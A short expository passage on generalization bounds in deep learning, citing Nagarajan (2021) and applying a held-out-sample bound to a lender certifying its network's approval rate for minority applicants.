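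Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, distinguishes predicting how well a network will perform from explaining why it performs well. With enough data, a held-out sample can give a bound as tight as we like, but it doesn't explain how the network does well on examples it has never seen. The lender can certify its network without that explanation, though certifying small differences requires many minority applicants. With ten networks, estimating the minority's approval rate to within 0.02 requires about 8,900 minority applicants.
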